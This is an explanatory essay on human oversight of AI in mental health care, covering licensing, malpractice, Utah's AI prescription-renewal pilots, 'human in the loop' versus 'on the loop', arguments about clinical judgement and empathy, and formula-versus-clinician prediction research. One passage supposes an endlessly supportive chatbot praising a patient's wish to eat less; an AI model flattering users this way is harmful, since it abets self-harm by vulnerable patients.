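# Human oversight of AI in clinical, forensic and risk decisions in mental health care

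## Decisions in mental health care and the roles AI can take in them

Human oversight of AI in mental health care means that a qualified person checks, supervises or can overrule software that talks with patients, assesses them or recommends what should happen to them. Psychologists, lawmakers and courts commonly go further and hold that a human professional must make the decision, with software helping at most. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), written by a work group in a division of the American Psychological Association (APA), describes psychologists already using AI to draft progress notes and case conceptualisations (therapists' working accounts of a patient's problems and what keeps them going). An AI system in Utah has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026.

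### Four kinds of decision

Therapists make many small decisions during treatment, such as what to ask next, whether to challenge a belief, and when to end treatment. Few people other than the patient see them make these decisions. In the United States, each state decides who may provide therapy. The American Psychological Association's *Model Act for State Licensure of Psychology Professionals*, a template for state legislatures that is still a draft for public comment, would license psychologists with doctorates and, under a separate title, practitioners with master's degrees. Both groups could provide therapy, as psychiatrists, social workers and counsellors already do under their own licences.

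Diagnosis and treatment planning involve larger decisions. A clinician decides whether a patient has, for example, depression, bipolar disorder or no diagnosable disorder, and then whether to offer therapy, medication, both, or a few weeks of waiting. The APA draft allows both grades of psychologist to do this work. Medication requires a prescriber, usually a physician or a specialist nurse.

Clinicians also make decisions about risk. If they think a patient may attempt suicide or hurt someone else, they can agree a safety plan, see the patient more often, warn other people or, in the most serious cases, start the process of detaining the patient in hospital against their will. Detention takes away a person's liberty, and in England three professionals normally have to agree to it. Rethink Mental Illness' *The Mental Health Act* lists them: two doctors, one with special training in mental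 disorders, and an approved mental health professional (a mental health worker trained in this law). According to the NHS's *Mental Health Act*, the detention can last up to 28 days under one section of the Act or up to six months, renewable, under another, and the patient can appeal to an independent tribunal. Emergency powers allow shorter detentions and require fewer people to agree. A hospital doctor can hold someone who is already an inpatient for up to 72 hours, and certain nurses can do so for up to six hours.

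American law varies more. A comparison of the statutes in force in November 2014 found that every state allowed a brief emergency hold, most often for up to 72 hours, and that police in every state could detain a person who seemed an imminent danger. Only 22 states required a judge to approve the hold, and five did not guarantee that a qualified mental health professional would assess the person during it. So a police officer with no clinical training sometimes makes the first decision to detain someone.

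The fourth kind of decision is an opinion for a court. A forensic assessment is a psychological or psychiatric evaluation to answer a legal question, such as whether a defendant understands the proceedings well enough to stand trial, or whether a prisoner would be dangerous if released. The examiner gives an opinion and the court decides. The American Psychological Association (APA) draft points out that the client in a court-ordered evaluation may be whoever commissioned it, rather than the person being examined. Entry to this work is more restricted. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires a licensed or certified psychiatrist or psychologist for examinations that federal courts order under its chapter on mental disease. The APA draft reserves forensic assessments, along with evaluations of parental fitness and of medical capacity (whether a patient is able to make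 a treatment decision), for people with doctorates.

All four require clinical judgement, which means reasoning from incomplete information about one patient to a decision. This includes weighing values to answer questions that data do not settle, such as how long a detention a given level of danger justifies.

### Licences, supervision and negligence

A licence is a state's permission to practise. The New Jersey Legislature's *Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact Act* (2021), which lets psychologists work across state lines, gives two reasons for requiring one: to verify education, training and experience, and to "ensure accountability for professional practice". Accountability here means that a person must explain a decision and can be corrected, sanctioned or made to pay compensation for it. Licensing boards provide part of this accountability, since they investigate complaints, hold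 hearings and can suspend practitioners. The APA draft would give each board at least seven licensed psychologists and two members of the public with no ties to the profession.

People who do not yet hold a full licence practise under supervision. Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 858-010-0001* gives a fairly typical definition of supervision as an ongoing process in which the supervisor monitors the other person's performance and gives regular, documented, individual guidance. The definition does not require the supervisor to be in the room or to approve each remark before the trainee makes it.

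Courts become involved after harm has occurred. Malpractice is professional negligence, and *Malpractice Case Architecture*, a guide to suits against psychiatrists, lists the four Ds a plaintiff must establish: duty, dereliction, damages and direct causation. Such suits often follow a patient's suicide. Because a terrible outcome does not by itself prove negligence, the family must show that a doctor–patient relationship existed, that the psychiatrist failed to meet the duty it created, and that this failure led directly to the death.

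Courts judge whether a clinician was negligent against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the circumstances. They traditionally based this standard on custom, or what most practitioners do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law many courts follow, moved away from that approach. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that the revision defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians would regard as competent in comparable circumstances, and that a jury may sometimes find customary practice inadequate. States can choose whether to adopt the change, and many courts still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

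### What a language model is, and what it can do in a clinic

Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on vast amounts of text by having it predict words in a sequence until it can produce fluent passages. They then fit it to a task, either by giving it instructions and examples (prompting) or by training it further on selected material (fine-tuning). Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, contrast these models with older mental health chatbots such as Woebot, in which people wrote the content and fixed rules selected the reply. Those programs often responded poorly to messages their designers had not anticipated. A language model will answer nearly anything, and its developers cannot review its answers in advance. Long before chatbots,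 clinics and courts used statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule or model turns facts about a person into a score.

AI can take four roles in mental health care, and the role a system is allowed to take matters as much as how the system works. The most limited role is administration, which includes writing up session notes, scheduling and billing. The second is decision support, in which the software informs a professional who then decides. In the third, the software converses with patients while a clinician supervises. The fourth is autonomous action, in which the output reaches the patient or takes effect without a professional approving that case.

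Stade and colleagues describe a similar progression for one treatment, cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. At the assistive stage, a model chats with the patient to collect last week's sleep diary, which saves time in an ordinary session. At the collaborative stage, it summarises the diary and drafts a new sleep schedule, and the therapist corrects the draft before discussing it with the patient. At the autonomous stage, it delivers the whole course of treatment over several sessions. Stade and colleagues borrow the scheme from self-driving cars, where the stages range from emergency braking to a car that needs no driver.

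In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) think the car is a poor model for therapy, which is harder to specify and much harder to score. Their own five-level scale measures ability. A level 2 system can manage a single session. A level 4 system handles most of a treatment but needs a human for crises, ethical problems and unusual cases, and cannot make high-stakes decisions. A level 5 system could treat almost anyone, but in July 2026 Schuster and colleagues called this level "purely hypothetical with current technology".

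A system counts as autonomous if nobody approves its output, regardless of how well it performs. Schuster and colleagues note that fairly simple systems can work with patients at a high level of autonomy. General-purpose chatbots already do. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites a finding by McBain and colleagues that one in five adolescents use AI for mental health reasons, presumably mostly without a clinician involved.

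The stakes also depend on the task. Daniel Barron, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, compares a scheduling assistant that confuses two time zones with a system that makes a mistake when checking a patient's medications. He thinks regulating "AI" as a single category makes about as much sense as regulating "drugs" as a single category.

### In the loop and on the loop

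A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each AI output before it takes effect. A human "on the loop" monitors the system, reviews flagged or sampled cases and can intervene, but does not approve each output.

Utah's prescription pilot starts with a human in the loop and later moves to a human on the loop. Doctronic's system checks whether a renewal is appropriate and can send it straight to the patient's pharmacy. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may prescribe in that class by itself. After that, reviewers look at a random sample of about 10%, so most patients get their renewal without a clinician having looked at the request.

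Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reports that Legion, a virtual psychiatric clinic, plans to start a pilot by the end of 2026 in which AI renews prescriptions for patients who are stable on common treatments for depression and anxiety. The AI cannot start a drug or change a dose. A clinician will check each of the first 250 requests before the renewal goes through, and unclear or riskier requests will also go to a clinician. Handing a case to a clinician because it is risky or outside what the system may do is called escalation.

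The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal rules do not technically let an AI program handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to step in. The Utah Department of Commerce describes its agreements as 12-month tests and says they are not an endorsement of the technology. In April, the state's medical board asked for a halt to the Doctronic pilot, but state officials declined, Constantin reports.

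The terms for human oversight are not settled. Stade and colleagues use "human in the loop" both for a therapist who edits each message before it is sent and for one who watches a chatbot's conversation and takes over if it goes wrong. A therapist who edits each message can stop a harmful one before it reaches the patient, but one who is watching may react only after the patient has read it. The second arrangement is therefore better called "human on the loop", and its chatbot is autonomous in the sense given above even though a therapist is watching.

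### The case for human professionals

John Gavazzi, a clinical psychologist and longtime teacher of professional ethics, argues in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Replace Human Psychologists* (*Psychotherapy Bulletin*, December 2025) that people should keep making these decisions. He begins with licensing, noting that no state board recognises a non-human applicant and that Illinois has barred AI from giving therapy or making clinical decisions by itself.

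Gavazzi's main example of judgement is a patient who talks of suicide. The psychologist has to consider how immediate and lethal the intention is, whether the patient has the means, what family support there is, and whether the history is one of impulsive acts or long despair, then weigh all of this against the patient's freedom and the future of the therapy. Gavazzi holds that clinicians learn to do this through training and experience with people, and that an AI system, working from probabilities, "cannot genuinely grasp the weight of removing someone's freedom". He also expects difficulty in court, because nobody could trace the system's reasoning well enough to defend it.

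Gavazzi also argues that after a mistake, a board can suspend a psychologist, fine her or send her for retraining, but can do none of this to software. Liability would fall on developers, hospitals or vendors, who need not be licensed mental health professionals, and it is unclear whether a court should judge an AI against a competent psychologist or some new standard. A flaw in a widely used system for assessing suicide risk could also affect thousands of patients before anyone noticed, whereas one psychologist's malpractice harms a limited number. He concludes that AI should assist psychologists and not replace them.

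Many people in the field agree. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy work group that included Gavazzi made human accountability one of its six principles, though its report is not APA policy. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, by different authors, calls the human in the loop a "non-negotiable default".

The case rests on three claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true. The judgement claim is that AI lacks what these decisions require, including the empathy and attunement that Gavazzi considers central to therapy. The accountability claim is that nobody can discipline an AI system or hold it liable. The oversight claim is that having a human professional in charge therefore protects patients. Licensing rules don't add a fourth claim, because they only describe current law. As a reader, M.A.E. Merbis,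 commented under the article, these rules assume human practitioners because they were built around them.

These claims could be true or false independently of each other. An AI system might assess suicide risk more accurately than most clinicians and still be impossible to discipline. Or a legislature might make the developer pay for every harm, which would give an injured patient somebody to sue but would not change how well the software assesses risk.

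The oversight claim does not follow from the other two, that AI lacks judgement and that nobody can hold it to account. Even if both are true, adding a clinician helps the patient only if the clinician notices the bad recommendation and changes what happens next, which takes competence, information, time and the authority to overrule the system. Meaningful oversight has all of these and corrects the outcome when it is wrong. A clinician can sign off on a recommendation without any of them. Stade and colleagues list one such risk in their collaborative stage: busy therapists may not check the drafts, especially if their caseloads go up because AI is helping. Finding out whether reviewers catch the errors requires evidence of how they behave at work.

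## What clinical judgement is and why software is said to lack it

Gavazzi's claim that AI lacks judgement is hard to test without an account of what judgement is. Most writers describe it by what a good clinician does. Christine Tanner's model, popular in nursing, has four parts: noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting. *Clinical judgement processes of midwives engaged in in-hospital midwife-led births* summarises the model as one in which the nurse also improvises, depending on how the patient reacts. Alves and Alves (2025), in *From data to meaning*, stress weighing competing considerations and acting responsibly under uncertainty.

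Clinical judgement in mental health care consists of six activities. A therapist notices what matters in what a patient says and does. She seeks missing information. She forms an explanation of this person's problem, which may differ from the textbook explanation of the diagnosis. She weighs values, such as the patient's privacy against his safety. She chooses when to act, since a question that helps in the fifth session might drive him away in the first. And she revises her view when his response doesn't fit it.

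Knowing a great deal isn't enough to do all of this well, and neither is prediction. Suppose a formula puts a patient's chance of attempting suicide in the next month at 5%. Someone still has to decide whether to phone her tomorrow or start the process of detaining her, and that depends on how detention would harm her and what else might keep her safe. It is also hard to apply a figure for a group to one person. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* cites researchers who had worked out how likely abuse was among children with a certain history and signs. They called applying the figure to one child "a very delicate task", because it depends on what else the clinician knows about the family.

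Clinical judgement also differs from following rules. *Is it time to drop the 'knowledge translation' metaphor?* describes a prompt to offer a chlamydia test, which appears on a British family doctor's screen when the patient is between 15 and 25. The guideline is sound, but if the patient has just started to talk about her brother's death, a sensible doctor will probably leave the test for another day.

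### Practical wisdom

Medical writers often trace the idea of clinical judgement to Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom (*phronesis*) from scientific knowledge and from craft. Practical wisdom is the capacity to reason well about what to do in a particular situation that has no fixed answer. Montgomery (2009) argues in *Thinking about Thinking* that clinical judgement is practical wisdom. In her account, physicians reason backwards from signs to a cause, as detectives do, and learn from cases. Their maxims come in contradictory pairs, and she writes that "there are no rules for deciding which rule rules". For example, Occam's razor is to look for one disease that explains everything, while Hickam's dictum is that a patient can have as many diseases as he pleases.

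She concludes that computer programs will never take over diagnosis and the choice of treatment, because people and diseases vary and it is not obvious which patients are exceptions.

This is a good argument against a program that applies a fixed list of rules, but it is much weaker against a language model. Nobody wrote the model a rule for when to prefer Hickam's dictum to Occam's razor. It learned whatever it does in such cases from examples, which is fairly close to how Montgomery thinks medical students learn. The model may do this badly, as human clinicians do when they miss unlabelled exceptions, but the absence of a rule doesn't show that it must.

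In his 2008 review of Montgomery's book, *How Doctors Think*, the philosopher Tim Thornton complained that she contrasts judgement with a picture of science from the 1930s and argues largely by anecdote. In *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* (2006), he argues that nobody can fully codify good judgement and that even the use of research evidence depends on it. Alves and Alves support a popular division of labour in which AI gathers knowledge and automates tasks while practical wisdom stays "irreducibly human". If Thornton is right, this division is in trouble, because deciding which studies bear on a patient already takes judgement, and a system that does this well is doing some of the work they reserve for nurses.

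### Tacit knowledge

Experts often can't explain how they do what they do. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that she attends to the ride and relies on the small movements that make it up without focusing on them. If she turned her full attention to the movements, she would lose the skill. He thought diagnosis worked in a similar way. Textbooks list symptoms, but students have to learn at the bedside, with a teacher, to recognise a disease from them. He also describes how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking about.

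Polanyi accepted that motion studies could identify some of the movements in a skill, though never all of what the skilled person does. His point was that people could ride bicycles before anyone had done the studies. He didn't say that software can never acquire this kind of knowledge.

The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it is tacit, and Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives medical examples. Some knowledge stays tacit only because nobody noticed or mentioned it, as when a doctor who is running late misses his patient's annoyance. Some stays tacit because of the limits of the human body. A patient can't feel the small changes in her blood that bring on a rash, but a machine might measure them. Collins thinks people could in principle make both kinds explicit. The third kind, which he calls collective tacit knowledge,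 comes from living in a society. A patient who finds her new doctor kind is drawing on a sense of how doctors ought to behave, and Collins holds that no amount of computing could turn this sense into a complete set of rules.

A study by Henry's team bears on how much of a clinician's know-how is of this last sort. The team showed doctors and patients recordings of their own appointments and asked what they had been thinking. Most of the comments were about things they had simply not noticed at the time.

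A language model may not need anyone to write the rules down. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). An earlier team had interviewed expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and reduced their answers to three steps. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, written exchanges in which novices and experts had responded to the same mistakes, and had it work out the experts' steps. Each group of roughly 90 novice tutors then received the model's steps, the experts' own steps or no guidance. Novices given the model's steps scored closer to the experts than those given the experts' own. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the team compared its ratings with those of eight human tutors.

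So a model can recover some knowledge that experts have but can't state. Everything the tutors reacted to was on the page, though, which is rarely true in a therapist's office. Collins and Thorne (2026) raise a related difficulty in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Physicists Collins questioned had ignored a competently written fringe paper on gravitational waves, largely because of what they had learned from talking to each other. Language models learn from writing, so they miss such talk. Clinicians also learn a lot by talking, in supervision and on the ward. But Collins and Thorne say only that models "cannot or do not currently" access what is shared this way. If a hospital recorded its supervision sessions, with consent, a developer could train a model on the transcripts.

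### A request to "eat healthier"

In a hypothetical case, Martin, who is 52, tells his therapist, "I want to eat healthier. Can you help me make a plan?" His doctor has warned him about his blood pressure and he eats takeaway most nights. The therapist can help him choose a few meals, set targets and keep a food diary.

Anna, who is 20, says the same words to the same therapist. She has been skipping meals for months and hiding it, and by "healthier" she means eating less. Targets and a food diary would make her eating more restricted, with a professional's approval. The therapist should delay the plan, find out how Anna is eating, and probably arrange a medical check, because under-eating can do serious physical harm.

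Anna doesn't volunteer any of this. She keeps her coat on in a warm room. Her account of breakfast is oddly smooth, and she looks away when the therapist asks about yesterday's dinner. Two weeks ago she mentioned that she no longer eats with her flatmates. None of it proves anything, since she may just be cold and tired. The therapist has to notice that these details might belong together, then ask about weight, food rules and meals with other people without seeming to interrogate her. The therapist might think Anna began restricting food after a break-up and that it calms her. She has to decide how hard to press today, weighing Anna's privacy and trust against the danger to her health. Anna may not come back if she is pressed too hard, but she may be in hospital if the therapist waits a month. If Anna's answers and the medical check are reassuring, the therapist should drop the idea.

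A text-only system that receives just the one request can't tell Anna from Martin, and neither could a therapist who got it by email. The system can have knowledge of eating disorders and can ask questions before it answers. If it keeps a record of earlier conversations, it can connect the request with the remark about the flatmates. It can draft an explanation, set out the conflict between privacy and safety, and revise its assessment in light of Anna's answers. It won't see the coat or the look, and it has little control over timing because Anna can close the window. It also can't arrange a medical check unless somebody has connected it to a clinic.

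*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a transcript leaves out. Language models rated 100 possible symptoms from transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, while 108 mostly early-career clinicians rated them from the videos. Overall accuracy was similar for the clinicians and the best models. But nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and blunted emotional expression, have to be seen. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 marked these "not assessable" in 17 of 27 ratings, and in the schizophrenia interview it got none of the nine right.

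The clinicians' most common mistake was to give a definite rating where the expert panel thought the interview didn't allow one. GPT-5.1 flagged missing information more readily, sometimes too readily, but this tendency would be useful with Anna. The study can't show whether a model would have asked the right questions to get that information, because a human interviewer had already chosen the questions.

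Anna might also tell a machine more than she would tell a person. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people often disclose more to virtual agents because they worry less about being judged. Anna is hiding how she eats, so what she discloses could matter more than the coat.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

People who say that software cannot exercise judgement may mean that this is impossible in principle, however well the software is built. They may mean that today's systems do it too badly or too unevenly to be trusted, though better ones might be reliable enough. Or they may mean that law or ethics does not permit it, whatever the software can do.

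Each of the three meanings needs different support. Test results can show that a system is unreliable, but not that the next one will be. Gavazzi uses all three meanings. His remark about the weight of removing someone's freedom concerns what is possible in principle, and his point about licensing boards concerns permission. He also writes that AI "currently" cannot replicate the understanding a therapist needs to keep a patient's trust, which implies that later systems might. The system that can't see Anna's coat is also a case of "not yet reliable", since a camera might fix the problem.

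### The argument from empathy

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make the most careful case for impossibility. They allow that AI will eventually simulate many forms of thought, including emotional reasoning, and they have no objection to its use in diagnosis. Their argument concerns care, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Patients do better when a clinician empathises with them in real time.
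2. Empathy means imagining how a situation feels to this particular person, guided by emotional resonance and by attention that aims to help.
3. An AI system can only apply general representations and rules to a patient's data. It does not resonate with anyone or aim to help.
4. So AI cannot provide empathic care.

They cite three groups of studies on the benefits of empathy. Patients hint at their emotions and hold back details until they sense that the doctor is attuned to them. They are more likely to follow treatment when they trust the doctor, which they do when the doctor seems genuinely worried. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised with them when discussing the diagnosis coped better afterwards.

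All these findings are about what patients perceived. If Anna opens up because she feels understood, she may do so even if nothing that responds to her feels concern. Montemayor and colleagues come close to granting this. To avoid resting their case on the mystery of consciousness, they write that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning no particular inner feelings. In their account, the patient has to feel that someone is empathising with her, and the clinician has to follow her emotional shifts attentively.

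Their definition is also open to challenge. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring AI to also feel holds it to a stricter standard than the one normally used for doctors.

If we set feeling aside, the argument depends largely on the claim that AI has no aim of helping. Montemayor and colleagues say that a system without autonomy and motives of its own could only "care" for people by accident. But if a system responded well to thousands of different patients because its developers had trained and tested it to do so, it would be odd to call that an accident. Montemayor and colleagues could still reply that the helpful aim belongs to the developers. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether the system's next reply to Anna will be good.

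There is better evidence for the more modest claim that AI is not yet reliable here. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (Yirmiya and Fonagy, 2025) reports that people rated responses as more emotionally attuned when they believed a human had written them, even when the wording was identical. In emotionally difficult situations, people were willing to wait much longer for a human reply than take an immediate one from AI. Yirmiya and Fonagy add that patients in some therapies learn by being curious about the therapist's mind, and they see little value in exploring the "mind" of a chatbot. This is a serious limitation for those therapies, and probably a smaller one for something like a sleep programme. People's reactions to AI may also change as they get used to it, so these findings do not show that reliable AI is impossible.

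Montemayor and colleagues also give an ethical reason for not permitting certain uses and descriptions of AI. They argue that simulated empathy manipulates a patient by triggering responses that only a real companion should trigger. This seems right if she believes a human is writing, and Inzlicht and colleagues, who are much keener on empathic AI, also call undisclosed use dishonest. Montemayor and colleagues accept that a tool she knows is software, such as a "smart journal", could help her reflect. But they object to calling it empathy, because they fear that health systems short of money will use the label to justify funding less human care.

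Empathy can also lead to poor judgement. An endlessly supportive chatbot might praise Anna's wish to eat "healthier". Inzlicht and colleagues warn that unconditional empathy can abet harmful behaviour.

### The argument from lived and bodily experience

Writers usually assert this argument without explaining it. For example, Onah and Gwar (2025), in *From Clinical Judgment to Machine Learning*, state that AI cannot grasp the lived reality of clients but give no supporting argument. The full argument would be that understanding someone's suffering requires having a body and a life of one's own, that clinicians need this understanding to respond well, and that software has neither a body nor a life.

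Yet clinicians routinely treat conditions they have never experienced. Most psychiatrists have never heard voices. They learn what hearing voices is like from patients, colleagues and books, much of it through language. Montemayor and colleagues themselves say that empathy is not a matter of imagining how we would feel in the patient's place. Some shared experience surely helps, and a therapist who was once ashamed of her own body may notice Anna's tone sooner. But she may also start to see her own story in other clients. In *Uncovering the tacit*, a study of obstetric nurses, one nurse who had handled a severe haemorrhage said she now orders a blood test for even slight discomfort.

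A health professional interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* described judgement as combining what patients say, what they leave unsaid, how they look, 20 years of similar patients and gut feeling, and added that no algorithm would ever process all of it. Most of this is evidence, and a system could receive at least some of it through a camera and a microphone. Gut feeling is harder to assess, because the person who has it can't say what went into it. Merbis, replying to Gavazzi, pointed out that therapists can't always explain why they made a particular intervention. If opacity disqualifies software, it should count against some good therapists too. One can at least check how often a therapist's judgements or a system's outputs turn out to be right.

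*Why care resists coding* starts from the premise that software has no body, which is true of chatbots, and argues that care is an embodied practice grounded in mutual vulnerability. It mainly objects to AI that replaces a clinician's relational work, and it mostly discusses current systems. Yirmiya and Fonagy think advanced sensors could let AI respond to muscle tension and tone of voice. AI that detected these cues would still not have a life of its own.

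The argument supports the claim that software's clinical judgement is not yet reliable, most strongly for systems that work from text alone. It also shows that no improvement in software will satisfy some patients' wish to talk to someone who has also been hungry, afraid or bereaved. But they would be missing human company, which they might reasonably want even if the software's judgement were better.

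### The argument from moral weight

Gavazzi cites Montemayor and colleagues for the remark about the weight of removing someone's freedom, but their paper is about empathy in medical care and doesn't discuss detention, so the claim needs its own argument. One starting point is *In the Literature* (2006), a commentary on the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, which holds that people who practise medicine well do so as moral agents. One could then argue that detaining a patient sacrifices one serious good for another, so a person must grasp what each is worth to decide well, and that only someone who can care about the outcome can grasp this. On this argument, software can't decide well because it doesn't care about anything.

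A clinician can decide well without feeling anything about the decision. A psychiatrist at the end of a night shift may feel nothing as she signs the form, but her decision is still sound if she has considered the danger, the alternatives and the patient's wishes, and would have decided differently if the facts had been different. Researchers can test software for the same responsiveness. For example, they could tell it that the patient's sister can stay with him tonight and see whether the recommendation changes as it should.

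It's also doubtful that caring reliably improves a decision. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people will break norms of fairness to benefit someone they empathise with. But defenders of the argument have a good reply, based on Montemayor and colleagues' comparison of AI to a psychopath, who can read other people's emotions very well but feels no remorse. Such a person could pass an exam on the ethics of detention and then behave terribly on the ward. We count on conscience to govern what human clinicians do when nobody is checking. If a system has no conscience, we'd need strong evidence that it behaves as well in unfamiliar cases as it did in its tests.

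Philosophers disagree about what caring would take, but a hospital can measure how a software system behaves without settling whether it cares about anything.

The evidence on how language models behave is mixed. *The AI interviewer* reports that several models had matched or beaten the human average on situational judgement tests by 2024, and that people sometimes rated models' moral explanations as highly as those of expert ethicists. It also cites work showing that models' moral judgements change with the wording of the prompt and the method used to elicit them. If rephrasing the notes can change whether a system recommends detention, the system is not yet reliable enough to be allowed to decide.

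Someone could accept all of that and still hold that only a human should be allowed to detain another person. This claim is about permission, so it would hold even if the software were excellent. Alves and Alves give a reason of this kind. They argue that people acquire practical wisdom by making decisions and reflecting on them, so nurses who mostly consult a device will get less practice and may lose the skill. They cite the American judge Lois Forer, who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate. They propose that clinicians pay close attention to what AI recommends and keep making the decisions.

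## How clinicians compare with formulas and language models

Alves and Alves want clinicians to keep making the decisions so that they keep their skill. This would leave patients worse off if clinicians often overruled recommendations that were better than their own judgement. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem since 1954, when Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and therapist, published a book on it. He asked whether clinicians or formulas predict better from the same facts about a person.

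### Meehl's question

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. The mechanical method uses a statistical equation or table, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. The methods are compared only on how they combine information, so the facts themselves can come from a clinician. For example, a psychiatrist's rating of how hostile a patient seemed in an interview can go into the equation along with his age and previous admissions.

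Meehl found about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, and the formula did at least as well in practically all of them. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies on many aspects of health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that interviews give them an advantage.

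A 2006 meta-analysis covered only mental health practitioners. It included 67 studies from 56 years of research and again found a modest advantage for formulas, which was 13% in the most rigorous studies. The result varied with the type of prediction, setting, kind of formula and amount of information available.

An average advantage of this size is compatible with many ties. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, made 46 comparisons between rules and doctors in diagnosing 13 medical conditions. In 78% of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases. In a more recent mental health study, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists and a machine learning model predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was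 right for 67% of patients and the therapists for 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting that everyone would stop would have been right for 49%.

### Why formulas do well

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will drop out of therapy. It studies several thousand former patients and works out a score that gives two points if the patient missed the first appointment, one if he has dropped out before, and one if he lives more than an hour away. A therapist who knows the same three facts may take a missed appointment very seriously in a week when another patient has just quit, and hardly notice it a month later. She may also grow more pessimistic over the years without realising it. The score gives each fact the same weight regardless of who is on duty or how tired they are.

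The clinic also based its weights on what happened to patients. Therapists get much less of this feedback, since patients who stop coming rarely explain why. In the self-injury trial, therapists who were more confident in their predictions were no more accurate, and their accuracy did not improve as they saw more patients.

A formula may work only in the setting where it was developed. If most of the clinic's former patients were students, the score could fail badly with pensioners. Researchers check for this by external validation, which means testing a formula on people from a different place or period, but in psychiatry they often don't do it. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews in which only 20% and 30% of studies had externally validated their models. Onah and Gwar mention a model of treatment outcomes in schizophrenia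 that did not generalise. Meehl's finding is therefore a reason to trust formulas that have been tested on similar patients, which many clinics don't have.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described when a clinician should ignore the formula. In his example, an equation predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that he broke his leg this morning and is in a hip cast. The clinician should predict that he'll stay at home. The equation doesn't account for the cast because broken legs are too rare among cinema-goers for anyone to have worked out a weight for them.

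A striking fact about a patient can seem decisive when it isn't. This matters because many clinicians would say that their work is full of "broken legs", unusual facts that justify overruling a formula. Suppose a formula is right about 70 patients in 100, and a clinician overrules it for 20 of them. If there are only two possible outcomes, each override either corrects a wrong prediction or spoils a right one. A clinician who chooses her 20 cases no better than chance will on average spoil 14 predictions and correct 6, so the total falls from 70 to 62. To improve on the formula, she has to choose cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall.

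In practice, clinicians seem to override formulas too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed this research in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more bad changes than good ones. They thought clinicians might beat the formula by overriding it less often, but nobody had tested this properly. Similarly, in the self-injury trial, adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve its accuracy (65% with them, 67% without).

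Language models complicate the argument because they can use details in a patient's notes, such as a hip cast, that an equation with three inputs leaves out. The broken leg was the best example of something a human could do and a machine couldn't, but it no longer holds for language models. These models might also make too many exceptions, as clinicians do.

### Whether experience helps

Gavazzi holds that clinicians acquire judgement through training and experience with people. If so, a therapist's patients might do better as the therapist gains experience. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, checked this in the records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at the counselling centre of a large American university. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life before each session. Most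 earlier studies had compared experienced therapists with beginners, who may differ in other ways, but this one followed each therapist over time, for nearly five years on average.

The therapy worked about as well as it does in clinical trials, but the therapists' results got very slightly worse with experience. Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, and this figure shrank by 0.012 a year, or about one fewer success per 148 patients. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for patients' initial distress, the length of treatment and each therapist's caseload. However, about 39% of therapists improved, and on average therapists became slightly better at keeping patients past the second session.

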